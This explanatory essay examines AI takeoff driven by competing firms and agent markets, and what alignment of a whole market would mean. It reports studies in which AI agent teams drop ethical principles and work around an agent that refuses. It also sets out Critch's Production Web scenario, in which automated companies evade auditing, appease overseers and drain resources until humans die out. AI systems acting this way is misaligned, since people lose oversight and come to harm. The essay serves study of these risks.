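# Alignment Without a Controlling Agent: AI Takeoff Through Competing Firms and Markets

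## What is a distributed, market-driven AI takeoff?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming or dominating the economy. In a distributed takeoff, no single AI system, firm or state directs most of what AI systems do. Several firms build AI, many more buy it, and their systems compete, trade and work for one another. Much of the early writing on takeoff instead described a single system making this transition before any other. A distributed takeoff is market-driven when prices, contracts and competition determine which systems firms build and what work those systems do.

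Researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want, have mostly asked whether a single system pursues the right goals. A distributed takeoff also raises the question of what outcome all the systems produce together, since that outcome results from many separate decisions and nobody chose it.

### One system or many

The short definition of takeoff in LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* assumes a single system. It describes the process by which "an Artificial General Intelligence" (AGI, a system that can do any task people routinely do) goes from some threshold, often human level, to being capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. This picture goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk. According to the survey *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, Yudkowsky expected one intelligence to outstrip the world's ability to control it, probably by repeatedly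 improving itself. The economist Robin Hanson objected that abilities were unlikely to grow so unevenly that one project, or even a small set of projects, would leave the rest of the world behind. He still thought AI might double the size of the economy within months, but he expected it to be an input to the whole economy, like electricity, rather than a sudden invention in one laboratory.

The number of systems and the speed of the takeoff are separate questions, though people often conflate them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Neither definition specifies how many firms or systems take part,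 but speed affects that number because rivals have less time to catch up in a fast takeoff.

A reader's comment on the same survey further divides the many-system case into one where the systems all advance without really competing and one where they compete hard. The commenter found the competitive version the most worrying for alignment. If no winner emerged, the systems might keep respecting property and other rights but put every available resource into competing, leaving little for people.

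### Development, supply and control

AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed replacing the argument about fast and slow takeoff with a spectrum from "concentrated" (one organisation in one country) to "distributed" (many organisations and countries). Barnett (2024), in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, agreed that this aspect of takeoff is highly important but thought the two words too ambiguous to use on their own. They could refer to the development of advanced models, the supply of AI services, or control over what tasks the systems perform. A few firms may dominate development yet license their models to many companies that run them for customers, while vast numbers of users direct what the systems do. Someone looking at development can therefore call AI highly concentrated while someone looking at control calls it highly decentralised, and both can be right. In October 2024,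 Barnett thought that development was concentrating, that supply was probably consolidating, and that control looked more diffuse.

For a takeoff without a controlling agent, the dimension that matters is how unified control is. Barnett pointed out that people who fear powerful AIs will all merge into one agent and seize power are assuming that control has become unified. Having only a few developers does not by itself unify control.

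One reader replied that the three dimensions form a chain, in which whoever develops or hosts the models can cut everyone else off, and expected this to happen during a takeoff. Barnett answered that Amazon has ultimate control over the servers it rents out, yet its customers decide what runs on them, because Amazon depends on their payments and could not use all those machines itself. Contracts and law might protect an AI customer as they protect someone with a bank account. Barnett conceded that we could be mistaken about who is in control, since a government could nationalise the whole industry.

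Barnett's answer describes normal business well, and it holds as long as developers need customers. A developer that could earn more by keeping its best models for its own use than by renting them out would no longer need them. Developers already keep some computing power for themselves. OpenAI split its 2025 computing power about evenly between research and serving users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

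### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

If control is spread out, general intelligence might be too. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sets out the "patchwork AGI hypothesis", which is that general intelligence may first arise from a network of narrower AI agents, without being present in any one of them. An agent here is a program, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks using tools such as web search.

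The argument starts from the uneven skills of AI models. A model can reason at the level of a doctoral student on a hard problem and then fail an easy one. Developers wrap models in scaffolding, code that supplies tools and fixes the order of steps. Scaffolding that helps in one domain tends to hurt in others, so agents gradually specialise.

The best general model is also too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy something cheaper that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialised one might still cost slightly less.

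Specialist agents are of little use unless work reaches the right one, so a distributed takeoff also needs a way to route work. An agent called an orchestrator breaks a job into parts and sends each part to an agent with the right skill or tool. This requires shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, that let agents find and use tools and one another's skills. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents.

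In one illustration, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. Agent A takes the job and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures to analyse trends. Agent A then writes the summary.

This example is modest, because somebody designed the pipeline and one agent with search, a document reader and a code interpreter could do all four jobs. The cost argument still holds, since firms may prefer four cheap agents to one expensive one, but the claim that *general* intelligence will appear first in a network gets weaker as single models get broader. The example also falls well short of the paper's own test, which requires a network to solve tasks that no member can solve, routinely and across a wide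 range of domains.

When this might happen depends on how much it costs to connect agents. The network stays sparse if connecting them remains expensive, but if the cost falls close to zero, the network could grow more complex faster than anyone builds safeguards. A better orchestrator could bring about the change suddenly, or skills could accumulate slowly without an orchestrator, as agents buy the ones they lack from each other. People might also be part of the network, doing narrow or physical jobs towards objectives that the agents set. Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody would notice when the change happened, which is part of why they propose rules for agent markets.

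A forerunner of the idea came from Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler objected that studies of superintelligence kept modelling AI as a mind with goals, an abstraction first made for human decision makers. He proposed Comprehensive AI Services as an alternative. In his slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he reasons that research and development produces AI systems, which perform tasks. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can automate it. The technology then improves itself, eventually leading to a set of services that can do whatever people want done, including creating new services. In this model, agents are one kind of product, and progress does not depend on them.

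On this view, self-improvement happens across the whole industry rather than in a machine that rewrites itself. But Drexler's services perform bounded tasks, while the agents in the DeepMind paper delegate, bargain and buy, so that paper covers more of what could go wrong between agents.

### How spread out AI is in late 2026

A handful of firms develop the most capable models. Epoch AI's explorer covers five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Its median estimates of their computing power at the end of 2025 range from the equivalent of 615,000 Nvidia H100 chips at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, there are four substantive sellers of closed models, meaning models whose developers keep the trained parameters private.

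No leading AI developer is far ahead of the others. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's capability index, with a Google model close behind (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison 2026) reported that a Chinese model was second on a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and that the best models of four developers scored between 53 and 58 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead.

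That Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Developers may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

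Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag between January and May 2026 at four months. Barry estimates six to seven months for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, though that estimate dates from 16 October, before Kimi's weights were public. Whether three months or six is a long time depends on how fast the takeoff is. If it takes years, followers remain competitive, but if it takes days, a developer with a three-month lead has no rivals.

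Hardware is more concentrated than the ranking of models suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Hardware is also concentrated geographically. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of it has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China.

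The growth of agents acting for firms is harder to measure. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) list efforts to use agents in software engineering, legal services, healthcare, scientific research and government, and expect agents to trade with each other too fast for people to supervise. Spending on computing is an indirect measure. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Demand for its models accounts for part of that spending, but the figure also includes research and does not separate agents from chatbots.

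### The case that power will concentrate

The same spending figure supports the view that the present spread will not last. A developer pays for training once and can then sell the model to any number of customers, so the largest seller can have the lowest training cost per customer, and few newcomers can spend $10 billion a quarter. The leading laboratories do not yet use most of the world's AI computing power, but Epoch AI thinks they may take a much larger share within a few years. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most usable AI computing power by 2028 (Wallstreetcn, *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*). Patel expects them to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so half of the new capacity would provide more computing power than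 everything installed before. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant firms could also use a crash to absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

Another reason is that AI agents can coordinate easily. Human organisations become harder to run as they grow, because messages pass through layers of managers who want different things. Tomašev and colleagues observe that AI agents can be copies of one model, exchange information at very high bandwidth, and all deal directly with a single coordinator. They suggest that this could make groups of agents very capable, but it could equally help one firm with a million copies outdo a thousand firms that have to bargain with each other.

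In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered among people on the spot, who cannot pass it all on. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether this argument still holds if AI can collect and process that knowledge.

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, say of two cafés in a chain. Each party puts in effort that no contract can specify, and they divide the proceeds afterwards. A manager who owns the café has something to fall back on if the bargaining fails, and so works harder at it. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction from headquarters multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and let α, between 0 and 1, be the share of that return the manager could get without headquarters. Central ownership then yields more in total whenever

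λ > 1 + 3α.

The 3 comes from the bargaining rule, which gives a weight of one half to the manager's value when acting alone and one sixth to the manager's value in partnership with headquarters. If a manager could get a fifth of the return alone, central ownership wins once coordination raises returns by more than 60%. It can also win below 60%, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

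Hayek's point applies when only the manager can hold certain knowledge. Headquarters gains nothing from owning an oven if it doesn't know what the neighbourhood likes to eat, so the manager should own the oven. But if AI can extract this knowledge from sales records and transcripts, headquarters can own it too, and the inequality above applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers.

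They find early evidence largely consistent with this, although the studies they review do not yet cover the far more powerful AI they have in mind. They also describe conditions that would still favour decentralisation. Firms can also grow larger without becoming a single firm. An industry that shrinks from fifty companies to five becomes much more concentrated, but nobody directs the whole of it.

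### Outcomes that nobody chooses

Economists have long studied how separate decisions add up to results that no one wanted, and three of their terms are indispensable here.

An **externality** is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Suppose a delivery firm's AI agent sends lorries down a residential street at five in the morning because the road is empty. The agent has done just what the firm wanted, saving it money and getting customers their parcels, but the residents lose sleep.

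A **public good** is something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for others. For example, a street lamp might cost £500 and be worth £100 to each of the ten shops on a road. Together the shops would gain £1,000, but no single shop will pay £500 for a benefit of £100, and each would prefer that the others paid, so the lamp won't be installed without some arrangement between them.

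A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing their own choice alone. For example, suppose two firms are each deciding whether to spend an extra month testing an AI product. If both test, each earns 10. If both skip the test, each earns 6, because faults put buyers off. If only one skips, it reaches the market first and earns 12, while the other earns 4. Each firm earns more by skipping, whether the other tests (12 rather than 10) or skips (6 rather than 4), so both skip and earn 6, though both would have preferred 10. Some equilibria are good, such as everyone driving on the same side of the road. In the testing case, though, neither firm can reach the better outcome by changing only its own choice. The Production Web, Andrew Critch's scenario of automated companies, extends this kind of problem to a whole economy.

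*Virtual Agent Economies* describes an emerging problem of this kind. A crash among trading agents could spread more easily to the human economy if the two are more open to each other, and Tomašev and colleagues stress that no single actor controls that openness. A bank that isolated its own agents would lose business, while everyone else's agents would keep trading.

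## What would it mean for a whole market of AI systems to be aligned?

An AI system has intent alignment if it tries to do what its user or owner wants. A market has no owner, so this definition does not carry over to it. The relevant property of a market is aggregate alignment, the degree to which the combined outcome of many AI deployments is what the people affected want. There are at least four standards for judging it:

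- Every agent serves its owner.
- Total welfare is close to the best achievable.
- People keep the power to correct the system.
- Anyone who suffers harm can reach an authority able to put it right.

A market could meet any one of these and still turn out badly for many people, so it matters which one someone means when they call a market aligned.

It also matters that they choose it beforehand. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that if every bad result counts as evidence of misalignment, people can blame any failure on misalignment and nobody can test the claim. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later did severe harm to society, someone judging by results alone would have to call that system misaligned, even though it did what people wanted given what anyone knew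 at the time.

### Every agent serves its owner

Most alignment research aims at this standard, which is hard to meet even for one agent. An owner's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values can differ from one another, and Großmann cites work in which bringing a system closer to one of these took it further from another.

Suppose developers have solved all that, and consider ten firms that sell AI services. Each earns 10 and runs safety checks on its products. A firm that drops its checks gains 3, but its faults cost each of the other nine firms 1, perhaps because customers start to distrust the whole industry. Each owner has put an AI agent in charge of spending and wants it to earn as much as possible. What the firms earn then depends on how many have dropped their checks:

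| Firms without checks | Earnings of each firm without checks | Earnings of each firm with checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 13 | 9 | 94 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 70 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 46 |
| 10 | 4 | – | 40 |

A firm earns 3 more by dropping its checks, whatever the others do. Once five firms have dropped theirs, all ten earn less than they did at the start, but each of the remaining five would still earn more by doing the same. The only Nash equilibrium is the last row, where all ten firms have dropped their checks and each earns 4. Every agent served its owner at every step, and keeping the checks would have cost its owner money.

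*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes the same pattern among language-model agents that share a reserve of energy. A withdrawal can meet one agent's current demand, but many withdrawals can drain the reserve and leave less for the group later.

Owners can also get very unequal service. In December 2025 Anthropic ran Project Deal, a week-long market in which its Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees. In some runs, each person had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. Baronchelli (2026) recounts in *Who governs the swarm?* that people with the stronger model sold for more and bought for less. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 in a run with the stronger model and $38 in a run with the weaker one. People with the weaker model did not notice, and rated their deals almost exactly as fair as the others did. Both models were trying to serve their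 owners, but one was better at it. This standard also leaves out anyone who has no agent.

AI agents can behave worse in a team than alone, even when they all work for the same firm. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 business tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. Ten were consulting jobs based on conduct that US regulators had alleged to be unlawful. One job was to raise a regional bank's profits, which a real lender had done through discriminatory loans. The teams met the business goals better but followed the published principles that the model's developer had trained it on less closely. On a scale from 1 to 7, teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored 2.92 points lower on those principles than a single agent did. Single agents refused more jobs, and refusals scored highly,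 but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded.

Shen and colleagues trace the gap to how teams divide work. An agent with a narrow part of the job tended to lose sight of the wider ethical constraints. When one agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. These teams cooperated on a shared goal, so the result is only indirect evidence about markets, though customers can bypass a scrupulous firm in much the same way. Großmann cautions that neither this experiment nor similar ones established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with.

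### When serving each owner is enough

Private interest does not always end in a loss like that of the ten firms. By the first welfare theorem, the equilibrium of perfectly competitive markets is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem has three main assumptions:

- There are no externalities.
- Nobody has market power, so every buyer and seller takes prices as given.
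- Markets are complete, which lecture slides from the University of Rome Tor Vergata (2025) define as every relevant good having a market with publicly known prices.

JoVE, a publisher of teaching videos, also lists perfect information, rational agents and the absence of transaction costs.

To prove this, suppose some other way of sharing out goods would make Maya better off and nobody worse off. Maya could not have afforded her new share at the market's prices, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new share must cost at least as much as what they bought, or they could have had something just as good and spent the savings on more. Together, the new shares would therefore be worth more than everything people could afford to buy. But firms already produce the most profitable output they can at those prices, so the economy cannot produce the extra value. The proof would fail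 if Maya's welfare depended on what her neighbour bought, if a firm could raise its price by producing less, or if something she cared about had no price.

When the assumptions hold, intent alignment is enough for an efficient outcome. If each agent gets its owner the best deal available at market prices, no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

The ten firms do not meet these conditions, because each firm's choice harms the other nine, which have no market in which to charge for that harm. If the nine could sell permission to drop safety checks, a firm would have to pay at least 9 to gain 3, so it would keep its checks. Sellers in real AI markets also have market power, because only a handful of firms sell the most capable models and each can influence the price.

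### How far an outcome falls short

When the theorem does not apply, the loss may be trivial or enormous. The price of anarchy measures it:

price of anarchy = best achievable total welfare ÷ total welfare in the worst equilibrium

For the ten firms, the price of anarchy is 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5. A value of 1 would mean that even the worst equilibrium achieved the best possible total, so a market meets the welfare standard if its price of anarchy is close to 1.

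Two markets can have the same price of anarchy but need different remedies. Suppose the ten firms are instead choosing between two protocols for connecting their agents. Each earns 10 if all of them use the newer protocol and 4 if all use the older one, and a firm that uses a different protocol from the rest earns nothing. The worst equilibrium is again worth 40, so the price of anarchy is again 2.5. But here the good outcome is also an equilibrium, so if the firms agree to switch on the same day, none of them will want to switch back. An agreement to keep safety checks would not hold, because each firm would still gain 3 by breaking it. The price of stability is the same ratio calculated for the *best* equilibrium, and it is 1 for the protocols and 2.5 for the safety checks.

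The answer also depends on whose welfare goes into the total, because an industry could look perfectly efficient if the total leaves out the people it harms. Suppose that dropping the checks harms the public instead of the other firms, so that each firm that drops them gains 3 and the public loses 9. When all the firms drop their checks, their combined earnings rise from 100 to 130. This is the most they can earn, so the price of anarchy for the firms alone is 1. Including the public's loss of 90 reduces the total to 40 and brings the price of anarchy back to 2.5.

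The price of anarchy also depends on the starting level. If each firm had earned 20 at the start, the same loss of 60 would have given only 200 ÷ 140, or about 1.4. A total also doesn't show how earnings are divided among firms. Ten firms that earn 10 each have the same total as one that earns 91 and nine that earn 1 each.

### Whose wants count

Markets weight people's wants by how much they will pay, which depends on how much they have. Suppose a landlord offers £200 for the last available hour of an AI legal agent to polish a contract, while a tenant facing eviction can offer only £20. The landlord gets the hour. This is Pareto efficient, because giving the hour to the tenant for £20 would leave the landlord worse off. An economy in which one person owns nearly everything can also be Pareto efficient. Most people get their spending money from work, so this weighting could become harsher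 if, as some writers argue, societies serve people largely because they need them.

An alternative is to ask people to rank the options and then combine their rankings. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this has limits of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* sets out four conditions that a method for combining preferences might reasonably have to meet:

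- **Unrestricted domain:** it works for any coherent set of individual rankings.
- **Weak Pareto:** if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single person's preferences always prevail.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

Except in the simplest cases, such as a choice between only two options, no method that produces a coherent group ranking meets all four.

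Majority voting shows the difficulty. Three people are voting on whether a town should spend its AI budget on health, schools or transport. Ana ranks them in that order. Ben prefers schools, then transport, then health, and Chloe prefers transport, then health, then schools. Ana and Chloe prefer health to schools, Ana and Ben prefer schools to transport, and Ben and Chloe prefer transport to health. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so no option is the majority's overall choice, and whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner.

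Arrow's conditions use only the order in which people rank options. Adding up welfare, as the price of anarchy does, avoids the theorem by also counting how much each person gains or loses. But then someone has to decide how to compare one person's gain with another's, and comparing them in money again favors the rich. "What the people affected want" therefore has no single meaning that everyone must accept.

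Großmann draws a similar conclusion about the training of AI models, and considers a reply by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, who propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but objects that it replaces the problem of choosing values with the problem of defining a fair process. That still seems like progress, since people who disagree about outcomes can often accept a procedure, as they do in elections.

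### A bias that no agent showed alone

A market's customs, such as its standard terms or what counts as a serious offer, can arise without anyone deciding on them, unlike a fair process, which needs somebody to run it. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether AI agents develop conventions this way.

The researchers used the naming game, in which pairs of players try to pick the same name. Each population usually had 24 agents, all running on the same language model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and if they differed, both lost 50. An agent could see its own last five interactions, but its prompt did not mention that it belonged to a group, and nothing rewarded the group for agreeing. The researchers shuffled the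 list every time so that the order could not favour any letter.

With ten letters to choose from, populations of all four models tested came to agree on a single letter. Another version offered only two letters, Q and M. Lone Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from a fair coin. Yet all 40 populations of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. So did all 40 populations of Llama 3 agents, 36 of 40 with Llama 2, and 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although none of these models showed a significant preference when alone. The Claude result is weak evidence by itself, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

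The bias came from how the agents reacted to their history. A Llama 3.1 agent almost always repeated its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. This treated the two letters about equally, and second choices were still balanced. On the third choice, however, an agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time, while an agent that had played Q against M and then M against Q chose Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the most likely histories, the chance of choosing M had risen to 56%. Agents then met M more often in successful rounds, which reinforced it until all the agents used it.

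In one sense, then, each agent did have the bias, but a test that started with an empty memory could not reveal it. Testing a lone agent on every possible history would help, but the tester would also need to know how often each history arises, which depends on the other agents. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how four models responded to every possible memory for eleven pairs of words, then simulated populations of different sizes. Interaction strengthened some existing preferences, reversed others and sometimes created new ones. For example, lone Llama agents preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". In small groups, early chance events could determine which word the group chose, but above a certain size, which ranged from two agents to about 10,000,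 every population that reached agreement chose the same word. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) also reports that chance matters less in larger populations.

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the language models in the original study may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by Flint Ashery and colleagues, answers that knowing the game gives a model no reason to favour one letter, because every letter earns the same reward. This is a good answer about the bias, though the models' agreement is unsurprising.

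Nobody loses when a population of agents settles on M instead of Q. The agents followed their instructions, and the population could not have earned more by agreeing on a different letter. The population would therefore pass a test of whether agents serve their owners and a test of total welfare, yet it acquired a preference that no one chose. That preference would have mattered a great deal if the options had been two groups of job applicants.

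### The power to correct the system

An outcome nobody chose is less worrying if people can change it. Under this standard, people do not need to know in advance what a good market looks like, as long as they can notice and fix mistakes. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that people should have a say in the values of AI agents' institutions as long as people bear the consequences.

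Control over each agent does not give people control over the market. Each of the ten owners can order their agent to restore its safety checks at any time. But if only one firm does this, its earnings drop from 4 to 1, while the other nine firms' earnings rise to 5. No owner can bring back the outcome they all prefer by acting alone, so they would need some way to act together.

A settled outcome can also be hard to shift. In a further experiment, Flint Ashery and colleagues took populations that had already agreed on one letter and added agents that always played the other. It took 16 of these agents in a population of 24 to make Llama 2 agents abandon M, but only one in a population of 48 to make Llama 3 agents abandon Q.

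The position of dissenters in a network matters as well as their number. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents on networks where a few had many connections and most had few. The median share of dissenters needed to overturn a convention was 3% when they occupied the best-connected positions, 16% in random positions and 35% in the least connected. In a real market, a large platform might hold the best-connected positions and could then correct a bad convention with few agents, but an attacker who took over those positions could overturn a good convention with equally few.

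Removing the cause of a bad outcome may not reverse it either. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeatedly picked one agent from a population, showed it which of two opinions, A or B, each of the others supported, and asked it to choose. Let m be the share supporting A minus the share supporting B. For almost all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions they tested, the probability that an agent chose A closely followed

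P(A) = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

Here h is the model's own leaning towards A, β is how strongly it tends to follow the majority, and tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. For example, if β is 2 and h is 0.1, an agent chooses A 60% of the time when the others split evenly, but only 4% of the time when 95% of them support B. A population that starts divided will usually move to A, while one that starts at B can stay there for a very long time despite the model's leaning towards A.

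De Marzo and colleagues then added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a population of 50. The 50 changed their opinion and kept the new one after the 35 were removed. On a question about renewable energy, the model's own leaning was strong enough that even 225 fixed agents had no lasting effect. The study defines alignment narrowly, as an agent following its own default opinion, but the result is directly relevant to correcting a market, because the market's habits may persist after a regulator bans a harmful practice.

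People may also stop wanting to correct a market, even if they still have the power to do so. Großmann points out that AI systems can change the preferences people later use to judge them. For instance, widespread use of AI agents might make people more willing to let agents make decisions. A majority with the power to correct a market can also use it to protect itself while leaving a minority to bear the harm.

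### Reaching someone who can put it right

Baronchelli, who co-wrote the naming-game study, starts from the person harmed. The test is whether that person can reach someone with the authority to remedy an outcome that many agents produced together.

Baronchelli explains the difficulty with a distinction from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). An "actor" represents an "author", who owns the actor's words and deeds. A contract that the actor makes with the author's permission binds the author, just as a purchase that an AI agent makes within its authority binds its owner. But when thousands of agents deal with each other, they also converge on going prices and standard terms that nobody authorised. Suppose letting agents' AI systems across a city gradually converge on requiring six months' rent in advance. Each landlord approved the terms of their own lease, and a tenant who cannot find a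 home has nobody in particular to complain to. Tomašev and colleagues call this difficulty in tracing accountability a "problem of many hands".

In the ten-firm example, if an effective authority made a firm that dropped its checks pay the other nine for their losses, the firm would lose 6 instead of gaining 3. A charge on dropping the checks could have the same effect. But each of the nine loses only 1 when one firm drops its checks, so if bringing a complaint costs 2, none of them will bring one.

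People also have to know they have lost something before they can seek a remedy. In Project Deal, participants with weaker agents could see the price they got but not the price a stronger agent would have got them, so they had no reason to complain. Even excellent courts could leave this kind of harm uncorrected. A later remedy is also of little use when the harm is permanent.

Baronchelli would like different institutions to hold different powers over agent markets, but thinks it more likely that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly and that nobody will be able to settle disputes between platforms. Customers could then complain to a platform about its own agents, but would have nobody to complain to about harm caused by dealings between two platforms.

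## Can the outcome be bad if every AI does what its owner wants?

The outcome can be fairly bad. In the example of the ten firms that dropped their safety checks, the owners lose six tenths of their income, though they survive. Researchers disagree about whether competition between AI systems could kill everyone, including the people the systems serve.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2021 that the outcome could be bad even if every AI does what its owner wants. Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, who both work on risks from advanced AI, replied that the disasters Critch described were very unlikely unless the AI systems had stopped serving their owners.

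### Processes that continue whoever carries them out

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch defines a RAAP as a process that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the walk is robust. Whoever is in front chooses the route, but different people may be in front at different times, so the walk is also agent-agnostic.

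Redirecting a whole group can be easier than redirecting one member. To keep Sam from eating at that restaurant, it might work better to suggest another one to everybody than to talk Sam into leaving the others. Critch thinks some dangerous processes involving AI are similar. Aligning or shutting down one system or company may not stop them, and may even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies compete.

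RAAPs can be good too. Critch's examples include a proposed market in which private regulators compete to find better ways to control AI risks, and the routines that keep unusually reliable organisations running safely.

### The Production Web

In Critch's main scenario, several technology companies start selling software that can manage a business. It analyses a company's cash flow and communications, recommends more profitable decisions, and soon manages the staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they trade more and more with each other in materials, property, construction and utilities, and with factories whose robots can build almost anything. One company develops software that can also do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years nearly all human workers have left with generous retirement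 packages, and the companies form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

People live very well at first, which is partly why nobody stops the companies. Goods are cheap and plentiful, and competition law offers little help because it judges companies by whether consumers benefit. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors can no longer follow the money. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing" humanity. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, the companies are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then gradually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

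Critch then changes the details in three more versions of the story, and all four end in extinction. In the second, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In the third, banks automate themselves and keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on how the companies' spending benefits society. Some countries relax these rules to attract the companies and their economies boom, so stricter countries must follow or lose influence. In the fourth, which is much faster, software agents that broker deals in a new digital currency are working with almost every major company by day 150, and by the end of the first year they are putting up 100,000 free houses a day.

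They share a competitive pressure to produce, which Critch describes as a control loop. A thermostat is a familiar example. It turns on the heating when a room cools, whether the cold came from a window or a door. In the Production Web, if one company refuses to automate, its rivals take its customers, and if one country slows its companies down, production moves to another. Someone could therefore predict that machines will replace people even without knowing which firm or job will go first. Critch concludes that giving each AI system a strong preference for human survival isn't enough, and that people also need to reduce the competitive pressure and create more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other.

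Critch wrote the four versions to end the same way, so they illustrate the idea of a RAAP but aren't evidence that this particular one exists. One admirer of the argument found its economics unconvincing because, in the stories, a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Real companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against a new product. A weaker control loop might still produce the same outcome, but people would have more time to interfere with it.

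### Are these systems serving their owners?

Christiano objected that the Production Web describes ordinary misalignment. A company whose AI served its shareholders would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as possible, but it would hand over the proceeds when the shareholders asked for them. If oxygen were running out, its AI would work as hard to secure oxygen for people as it did to secure electricity for factories. He also asked why an AI running a company wouldn't explain to the board that it saw a disaster coming.

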